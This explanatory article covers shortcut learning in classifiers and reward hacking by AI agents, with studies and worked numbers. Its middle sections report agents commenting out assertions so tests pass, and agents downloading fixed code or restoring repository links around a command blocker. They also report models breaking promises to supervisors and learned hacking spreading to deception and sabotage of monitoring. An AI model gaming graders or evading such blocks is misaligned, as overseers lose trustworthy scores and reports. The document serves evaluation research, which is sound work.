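# How machine learning systems cheat on tests, and how to check that they solve the real problem

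## What does it mean for a machine learning system to cheat?

A machine learning system cheats on a test when it earns a high score without doing the task that the test's builders wanted to measure. Researchers who study image and text classifiers call this behaviour shortcut learning, spurious correlations or the Clever Hans effect, while those who train systems by reward call it reward hacking or specification gaming. It occurs both in systems that read one X-ray and output one word and in systems that work at a computer over many steps. In every case, what the score rewards differs from the intended task, meaning what the builders want a system to be able to do.

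### The parts of a test

A hospital might want software that finds pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its engineers collect several thousand images, and a radiologist gives each one a label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The engineers then split the images at random and use the larger part, the training set, to train a neural network, which is a program with millions of adjustable numbers. For each image, the network outputs a probability of pneumonia, and a formula called the loss converts the distance between that probability and the label into a penalty. Training adjusts the numbers a little at a time to lower the average loss, and no step in this procedure requires the network to base its output on the lungs.

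The engineers run the finished network on the remaining images, the test set, which were not used in training. They compute a metric, such as the share of images the network labels correctly. If they publish the test set and metric so that other groups can compare systems, they have made a benchmark.

This network is a classifier, which takes an image and outputs a label. Suppose the hospital instead gives the whole job to an agent, a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. The agent receives the training images and the unlabelled test images, writes and runs its own code, and submits a file of predictions. Software called the evaluation harness gives the agent its task, runs it, and collects and scores the output. The grader is the part of the harness that decides whether the output passes. Here it compares the file with the radiologist's labels.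 In programming tests it usually runs unit tests, small programs that call the submitted code and check the results.

The harness also keeps the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a flight-booking agent to illustrate how the trajectory differs from the outcome. The agent may end by reporting that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks only the final message cannot establish whether the flight was booked.

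### The horse that could not count

The standard example of an unearned score predates computers. In Berlin in 1904, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped out answers with its foot. Hans appeared to add, multiply, read, spell and know the calendar. Thousands of people watched, and nobody found a signal. Hans even answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out fraud. In September, a commission of thirteen men found no intentional trick and recommended further investigation.

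*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments Pfungst then ran with the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the total.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
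|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

To find out how Hans was getting the answer from the questioner, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. The cue was a movement of the head. Questioners bent slightly forward after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. Von Osten did not know he was making this movement. Pfungst could spoil the horse's answers by suppressing the movement and produce any answer he liked by making it on purpose.

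One of Pfungst's failed controls is as instructive as the successful ones. An earlier pair of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. If Pfungst had counted them as trials without sight, Hans would have seemed to answer correctly more than half the time when he couldn't see the questioner, and the true explanation would have looked wrong.

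Months of public demonstrations had not settled whether the horse was doing arithmetic or watching people's heads. The questions were new each time, and often the questioner was too, but nearly every questioner knew the answer, so more demonstrations of the same kind could not have settled it either.

Machine learning has a similar story, and it is probably false. In the story, an army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that the network was telling cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to the early 1990s and traces none of them to a primary source. The versions differ on the decade, the country, and whether the tanks were photographed on sunny or cloudy days. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email reproduced in the online discussion *machine learning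 and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalled suggesting from the audience, after a talk given about half a century earlier, that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No evidence has surfaced that the suggestion was correct.

### What a shortcut is

The pneumonia example, by contrast, comes from a documented study. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks that detect pneumonia work at hospitals outside their training data. The networks performed surprisingly poorly at new hospitals. According to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. It combined this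 with how common pneumonia was at that hospital, so it predicted fairly well while learning little about the disease.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They reach this definition by narrowing down all the possible rules for a toy problem, in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Most rules are useless, such as "answer star if any pixel is white", which fails because moons have white pixels too. Some rules overfit, meaning that they get every training picture right but fail on new pictures of the same kind. A memorised list of the training pictures would be the extreme case.

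Geirhos and colleagues point to three rules that still work on new pictures of the same kind. The first is based on shape. The second is based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The third is based on location, since the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network they trained used location, and it did no better than random guessing when they broke the link between location and category. Three of the same researchers stress in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* that location and shape were both valid solutions under the training setup. People expect shape to define the categories, but training tends to settle on whatever is easiest to learn.

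An ordinary random split cannot expose this. Training and test pictures come from the same process, so test accuracy estimates the probability that a rule correctly labels a fresh picture from that process. The accuracies of two rules can differ by at most the probability that the rules disagree on such a picture. If a location rule and a shape rule never disagree on these pictures, they get the same score, and a test set a thousand times larger would only measure that score more precisely. A random split does catch memorisation, however.

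Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 90% of the images from the first and 10% of those from the second. A rule that uses only the hospital's token, predicting pneumonia whenever the first hospital's token is present, is right 90% of the time on the training set and about 90% of the time on a random test set from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, where the X-rays have no such token and half the patients have pneumonia, the rule gives the same answer for every patient and is right only 50% of the time.

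Images from that third hospital form a shifted test, whose data deliberately differ from the training data so that a suspected shortcut no longer works. Real systems show the same drop. The networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* did well on held-out X-rays from their own dataset but lost half their predictive performance on those from another.

A shifted test detects only the shortcut its designer had in mind. If the test varies the size of the stars and moons, a system that counts pixels fails, but one that relies on their location can still pass.

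A more recent definition starts from features instead of test results. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) requires the researcher to first specify which features are relevant to the task. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, and a model that relies on one is using a shortcut. The paper's example is a classifier that separates water birds from land birds by looking at the background. Relying on the water is a shortcut if the task is to judge the bird by its body, but it is what the model should do if the task is to judge by habitat.

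The two definitions mostly cover the same cases. They differ when a model relies on a spurious feature that matches the label in every test anyone runs. The model is then using a shortcut by the feature-based definition, but test scores can't be used to detect it. An experimenter can apply the test-based definition of Geirhos and colleagues without looking inside the model, which is a practical advantage.

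### Three openings

The hospital's test can go wrong in three places.

The input may contain a clue, such as the metal token or the questioner's head. Often the clue is a dataset artefact, a regularity that comes from how the data was collected or labelled.

A system may have access to the answer. For example, the radiologist's labels for the test images might still be in a folder that the agent can open. Access to information that a system could not have in real use is called leakage. It can happen before the test, when the questions or answers are in a model's training data (training contamination), or during the test, when an agent finds the answer online or in leftover files. Hamin and Edelman call the second kind solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

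SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents repair old bugs in real open-source software. In logs of past runs, CAISI found OpenAI's o3 model downloading a newer version of the software, in which the bug was already fixed. The problem is common. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives results on four agent benchmarks, and the official versions of all four exposed solutions to some degree, through the code's stored history or web search.

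The grader may accept wrong work. Suppose that, because of a programming mistake, the hospital's grader skips every X-ray that has no prediction in the file and computes accuracy on the rest. An agent that answers only the dozen most obvious cases then gets a nearly perfect score. Hamin and Edelman call this grader gaming. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the bug to be fixed made an assertion fail. An assertion is a line that stops the program when a condition does not hold. OpenAI's o4-mini turned the line into a comment so that it no longer ran, and the unit tests passed even though the bug was still there.

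These openings overlap. An agent that copies the expected values from a test file into its code both obtains the answer and fools the grader. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking by whether the fix is to change what earns reward or to repair the system's environment, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

### Absorbing a clue and looking for a way round

After training, the pneumonia network's weights are fixed, and it applies the same computation to every X-ray without searching for the token or anything else. The token raises the network's output because the token and the pneumonia label appeared together in the training set. If the token is missing, the network does not switch to another method.

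An agent makes choices while the test is running. It can list the files, search the web, read the tests, and try something else when its first attempt fails, so it can exploit a loophole that appeared nowhere in its training data. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, points out that the ability to run code opens many new ways to find unintended solutions. The distinction between the two kinds of system is not perfectly clean, though, because developers now train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives a reward for success. A model may learn to game graders during that training and then do the same on the test. The distinction still matters to testers, who check a classifier by changing the data and watching the score but can read an agent's trajectory.

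Neither case requires an intent to cheat. Hans was not a fraud, and as far as anyone could establish, neither was von Osten. NIST holds that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deception, although it ties its definition more closely to the scope and rules of the task. Evaluators differ over borderline cases.

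An unearned pass is a task that counts as solved although the system did not do the intended work, regardless of who or what was at fault. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a case where it would be hard to blame the agent, which wrote all seven of the required tests but put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. The paper classifies this as a fault in the task's specification or its checking, not as reward hacking. In another of its cases, the agent was supposed to write a test file but fetched that file from a public website and reused the contents. Both cases make the score less reliable, but we learn much about the agent only from the second.

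### How much a shortcut adds to a score

Let p be the share of tasks that a system solves as intended, and let h be the share of the remaining tasks that it passes by a shortcut. Then

score = p + (1 − p)h

With p = 0.40 and h = 0.25, the score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55. Out of 100 tasks, the system solves 40 and passes another 15 without solving them. Those 15 are about 27% of its 55 passes.

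This is always true as a matter of counting. But we can read p as the system's ability, the score it would get if someone closed every loophole, only if we also assume that the system takes no shortcuts on tasks it could have solved properly. That assumption may be false. Suppose the agent could have solved 5 of those 15 tasks properly but took the shortcut because it was quicker. Closing the loopholes would then lower the score to 0.45, not 0.40.

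The score alone does not show what fraction of the tasks a system really solves. A system that solves 40% of the tasks and passes a quarter of the rest by shortcuts scores 0.55. A system that solves 55% and never takes a shortcut gets the same score, as does one that solves 10% and passes half of the rest by shortcuts. Shortcuts can also change rankings. A system that solves half the tasks and takes no shortcuts scores 0.50, so it ranks below the first system even though it solves more tasks.

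The distortion is worst on hard tests, because (1 − p) is largest when a system solves few of the tasks. At h = 0.25, a system that solves 90% of the tasks scores 92.5%, while one that solves 5% scores almost 29%, nearly six times the share it solved.

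## Why does training settle on a shortcut?

Training only lowers the loss, and a shortcut that raises a test score usually also lowers the training loss. Sometimes the shortcut is the best rule available for the training data. But networks also settle on shortcuts when the intended feature predicts the label just as well or better, which needs further explanation.

### When the clue is the better predictor

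Suppose the pneumonia network can use only two features of an X-ray: whether the lungs look diseased, which is the intended feature, and the hospital's token, which is a clue. Each feature is +1 if it points to pneumonia and −1 if it points away. Half the X-rays show pneumonia. The lung feature matches the label in 90% of cases and the token matches it in 95%, and their errors are independent for a given label.

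The network multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The loss on one X-ray is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Both weights start at zero, so every X-ray initially gets a probability of 50%. Training then calculates how fast the average loss would fall if each weight rose slightly. For a feature that is right with frequency q, this rate starts at (2q − 1)/2, which is 0.45 for the token and 0.40 for the lungs. Both weights therefore grow, but the token's grows slightly faster because the token is right more often, and the calculation doesn't take medical relevance into account.

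The weights stop changing when each equals its feature's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often the feature is right to how often it is wrong. That is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the token and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the lungs. No other rule based on these two features has a lower average loss.

| Token | Lungs | X-rays in 1,000 | Network's answer | Its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
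| right | right | 855 | right | 99.4% |
| right | wrong | 95 | right | 67.9% |
| wrong | right | 45 | wrong | 67.9% |
| wrong | wrong | 5 | wrong | 99.4% |

The network follows the token whenever the token and the lungs disagree, because the token's 2.94 is larger than the lungs' 2.20. The lungs therefore change the network's confidence but never its answer, and it is right on 950 X-rays in 1,000, as often as if it used the token alone. At a hospital where the token is random, the network's accuracy falls to 50%, although the lungs still agree with the label 90% of the time.

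More X-rays of the same kind or a larger network would not help, because the shortcut is already optimal for the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Any model that ignores the clue must score worse on an ordinary test, so engineers have to change the data or the objective.

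This network did at least learn to read the lungs. If the engineers noticed the problem, they could keep what the network had learned and refit the two weights on X-rays with random tokens. Deep Feature Reweighting, a popular repair method, assumes that a network has learned the intended feature, as this one did. According to *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), that assumption is far from trivial and lacks a theoretical justification. It fails in several experiments.

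### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph underneath. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pictures. When they shuffled the digits among the test images, the networks' outputs were no longer related to the labels. Shuffling the photographs had no effect. The photographs could also be learned, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% when trained on them alone.

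This is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. In one experiment, a simple feature was right 95% of the time, while many complex features were right every time. Networks that could score 100% with the complex features alone scored only about 95% when the simple feature was present, because they relied on it exclusively. Unlike in the two-feature example, ignoring the simple feature would have raised the score on an ordinary test. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not fix the problem, though Shah and colleagues note that this does not prove it unfixable.

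These datasets were artificial, so it's unclear how far the findings apply to real ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They gave a rigorous definition and established simplicity bias for networks with a single hidden layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* adds a proof for small networks meant to learn an exclusive-or, where the answer depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on. If the data also contain a simpler clue, it always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Both results concern networks far smaller than those in use.

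Simplicity only partly explains which features a network comes to rely on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it from the input. Its experiments varied the two independently and found that networks relied too much on easily extracted features and too little on better predictors.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains when more data should help. It treats learning as an attempt to write the shortest message that lets somebody else reconstruct the labels. The message has to describe a rule and then correct the rule's mistakes. For a clue that is right 95% of the time, the corrections take about 0.29 bits per example. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the clue, it gives the shorter message only when there are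 more than about 3,500 examples. But with enough data, a complicated, unreliable clue can also save more bits than it takes to describe, so a smaller dataset sometimes gives a more robust network.

On a semi-synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from feature to feature in the order this theory predicts. This is hard to reconcile with Shah and colleagues' networks, which kept using a 95% accurate feature despite having enough data to learn the perfectly accurate ones. Probably the compression account describes what training tends towards, but the path training takes can leave a network stuck before it gets there.

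Removing the simplicity bias altogether would also be unwise. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews a large body of work that attributes networks' ability to handle new data at all to this bias, and argues that its role differs from one image task to another. Earlier findings collected in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) indicate that part of the bias exists before training starts, since networks with random weights already lean towards simple functions.

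### Gradient starvation

A network can also get stuck on a shortcut because examples affect its weights less as it becomes confident of their correct labels. Each example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. That probability starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once the network is 99% sure of the correct label, so the example then pulls one fiftieth as hard. If the token has already made the network confident about nearly every X-ray, those X-rays do little to teach it about lungs.

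*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) worked out when it happens, using very wide networks with two classes and two features that are coupled during learning. Let s₁ be the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ the trained network's response to the weaker one. They proved that dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0, so strengthening the stronger feature reduces what the network learns about the weaker one.

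One illustration is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can get every position right by learning chess or by following the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, its loss is close to zero and nothing pushes it to learn chess, even though the book contains everything it needs to do so.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested a remedy on coloured digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%, so the shapes were learnable. Training on the coloured images with a penalty on large outputs raised the score to 68.4%. The penalty keeps the network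 from becoming so confident that its training examples stop affecting what it learns.

The penalised network still used colour. On blank coloured images it did as badly as the ordinary network, but its predictions were less confident, so the shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. However, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty with access to the test data, which an engineer who does not know about the shortcut could not do.

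A network can keep relying on a shortcut even when some training examples contradict it. For example, it may not learn to look at the lungs just because some X-rays carry a misleading token. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), the training data contained a feature that predicted the label perfectly and a shortcut that did not. After 50,000 passes through the data, a linear model still scored below 50% on a test where the shortcut was misleading. It had used the shortcut for the examples where it worked and memorised the rest, so the loss on the exceptions also fell towards zero.

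The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies this idea by training a network, identifying the main directions in its weights, and then training again while blocking changes along those directions. This forced the network to find new features, and in a difficult test it learned the complex ones without any information about what the shortcut was. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that language models are also starved of training signal, because common phrases use it up before the model has learned the rarer words that carry the meaning.

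### When chance picks the rule

A preference for simple rules doesn't determine which rule a network learns when several are about equally simple. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks with equally good scores on ordinary test data. To find out whether this matters in practice, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

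Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images from the ImageNet benchmark, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did little to predict its score on corrupted ones. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a test that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

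The same thing happened with networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Ten of them differed only in the starting weights for their final stage of training. They performed similarly on pictures from camera types in the training data, but their performance varied significantly more on a type that was missing from it. With the language model BERT, the random seed affected how strongly the model relied on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun referred to, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.

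If the data alone caused the problem, as in the two-feature example, every copy should have had the same defect. The differences between copies are partly good news, because some copies are better than others and no less accurate on the ordinary test. But this also means that the ordinary test cannot identify the better copies.

The random seed still matters in larger models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that when language models receive further training on standard language benchmarks, both their total scores and their answers to individual questions vary significantly with the seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models with different seeds became less alike during training. The larger models then grew more alike again, but the smaller ones did not.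 Agreement was strongest on frequent words and grammatical words. Because the study compared predictions of the next word, it does not establish that large models agree on the unusual inputs where D'Amour and colleagues found disagreement.

### How reinforcement learning strengthens an exploit

A classifier's shortcut relies on a clue that is in the data before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts are the data, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

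Suppose a coding agent's honest attempts pass 10% of the time and an exploit of the grader passes 90% of the time. If the agent uses the exploit with probability p, the simplest form of reinforcement learning pushes it towards the exploit with a strength proportional to p(1 − p)(0.90 − 0.10). There is no push at p = 0, because training cannot reward something the agent never tries. The push is almost thirteen times as strong at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.02, so an exploit can stay rare for a long time and then take over quickly. The push is also stronger on hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom pass.

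*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes training agents to fix bugs in copies of GitHub projects. A project's later history often contains the fix, so the team removed the copies' links to the online originals, along with other branches and tags. Later in training, agents restored the links or downloaded the projects again. Agents need the network to install software and read documentation, so the team left it on and blocked any command that contained both a link to a repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget". When it blocked a command, it told the agent that the action was prohibited.

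The report compares performance on SWE-bench Verified during training with and without this blocker. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the correct solutions with git commands as it became more capable. With it, the average run grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. After reading trajectories, the team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the hacking. However, the rule only matches text, so it could miss an agent that downloads a newer release of the software, as o3 did.

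Prohibiting a shortcut in the prompt does not reliably stop a model from learning it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), all four models tested learned to hack their graders during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Prompts that prohibited hacking only delayed and reduced it, and the models' written reasoning often disguised what they were doing. Hacking also emerged when the prompt did not mention it and the models knew about the test environment only from documents in earlier training.

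### From one exploit to a general aim

An agent might learn only a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, or it might learn to work out whatever the grader rewards and do it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the second, more general tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. For the same reason, training doesn't penalise either.

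Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model is reward-seeking by changing what it believes. They further trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewards a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is reward-seeking.

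The documents need to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what the leadership wants. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. When the documents included the conflict, the method mostly gave the right answer for three models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. It was weakest for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

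They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew as training went on, though the growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Results for conflicts between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

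A test of honesty produced a larger effect. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents. The belief that the grader valued honesty changed its behaviour, which is worrying because it suggests that the honesty depended on the grading. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

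Training that rewards exploits seems to strengthen a model's tendency to adopt the coding style its grader prefers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to edit the test files used to grade them. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Neither model's documents mentioned the exploit it had learned.

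The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints are not the model OpenAI released. The tasks were also mostly short. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, that result would be hard to interpret.

### Does learned cheating spread?

A model that follows a grader does not necessarily misbehave where no grader rewards it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether learning to reward hack leads to such misbehaviour. According to Rogero's overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), it drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety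 research. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

OpenAI had found a weaker effect a few months earlier. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o showed some misaligned behaviour after training on examples of reward hacking, yet scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment. A feature inside the model that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" had become more active, which they regard as a possible early warning. GPT-4o was trained on recorded examples, while Anthropic's model was trained through reinforcement learning. This might explain the different results, but the studies also used different models and tests.

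The most promising remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, then leave that statement out when people use the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that if the model hacks only under a prompt that permits it, training should lead it to associate hacking with that prompt and not with ordinary requests. The model also never practises disobedience, because the prompt allows the hacking.

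In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by editing the file that checked their answers. During training, they cheated in nearly 100% of attempts with a prompt that pointed to the loophole, and almost never without it. The drawback of such a prompt is that when nearly every success in a run is an exploit, the model gets little reward for learning to solve the puzzles.

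Prompts also appear to protect a model from the wider effects of reward hacking, which is difficult to do by other means. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training on synthetic documents could do the same, and found that it could not. The study's more forceful prompt instructs the model to hack whenever possible, to help developers find weaknesses, and describes this as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

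Inoculation can also leave misbehaviour that the usual tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler, with prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models behaved well on those tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if the new prompt was harmless or said the opposite.

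Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar flaw. In one experiment, 20% of GPT-4o's additional training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When prompts asked it to answer the same questions in the format of a Python string, which resembled the insecure code, 22.3% were misaligned. The good behaviour depended on the format of the prompt, much as the pneumonia prediction depended on a token, and a test without the Python format could not reveal this dependence.

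With inoculation, the problem shrank but did not disappear when the model trained on its own outputs or when the training examples included reasoning. Both conditions make the experiment more like the reinforcement learning in which Anthropic has used inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised training on fixed examples, so the size of the problem in Anthropic's own models is still unknown.

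## How do datasets give the answer away?

Many dataset artefacts come from the habits of the people who collected or labelled the data. Reading examples one at a time rarely reveals them, because each example looks fine and the pattern shows only across thousands. An easy way to find them is to hide the part of the input that the task depends on and see how well a system still scores.

### The partial-input test

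*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the partial-input test. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a model from scratch on what remains, and measures its accuracy on the cut-down test set. With current language models, researchers often skip the training and prompt an existing model with the partial input.

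The score means little without a baseline to compare it with. If 60% of the X-rays in a test set show no pneumonia, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" is right 60% of the time, which is called the majority-class baseline. For multiple-choice questions, the usual baseline is random guessing, which gets 25% with four options. A system that beats the baseline is using something in the visible part of the input that predicts the label. If nobody could do the task from that part alone, the system is using a clue that gives the answer away.

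Pfungst used blinders to hide the suspected clue from the horse while still giving it the arithmetic problem. A partial-input test does the opposite by removing information needed for the task and leaving the clue.

### Hypotheses without premises

The best-known results come from natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). In SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, the premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each, one per label. Nobody can tell whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption they haven't read, so a system that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

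Two groups checked this in 2018. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues used a neural network (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*). Both groups also tested MultiNLI, a similar dataset whose premises include fiction, letters and telephone conversations.

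| Test data | Majority class | Gururangan and colleagues, hypothesis only | Poliak and colleagues, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

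This measure is zero when a word and a label occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive when they occur together more often. Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. In their count for SNLI, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. Contradictions also made up 88% of the 108 cases with "sleeping", while neutral hypotheses made up 93% of the 44 with "tall" and entailments 90% of the 20 with "instrument".

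These words reflect quick ways to write a hypothesis. For an entailment, a worker could make the caption vaguer by replacing "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", or an exact number with a phrase like "at least two". For a neutral hypothesis, a worker could add a plausible detail or a reason that the caption didn't mention. For a contradiction, a worker could use negation or say that the person was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. The word "cat" also signalled contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

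The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their worked example turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment. Length was also a clue. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, while entailed ones were generally shorter, probably because workers made many of them by deleting words from the caption.

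The problem is how these sentences are distributed across the labels, which are all correct, so correcting individual examples would not help. Deleting the easy examples can create a new clue. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a network can learn that pattern instead.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets in all, and on six they did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains came where people had written the hypotheses, but other ways of creating them also left clues. In one dataset, software made false hypotheses by swapping words, which often garbled the sentences. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled as entailed.

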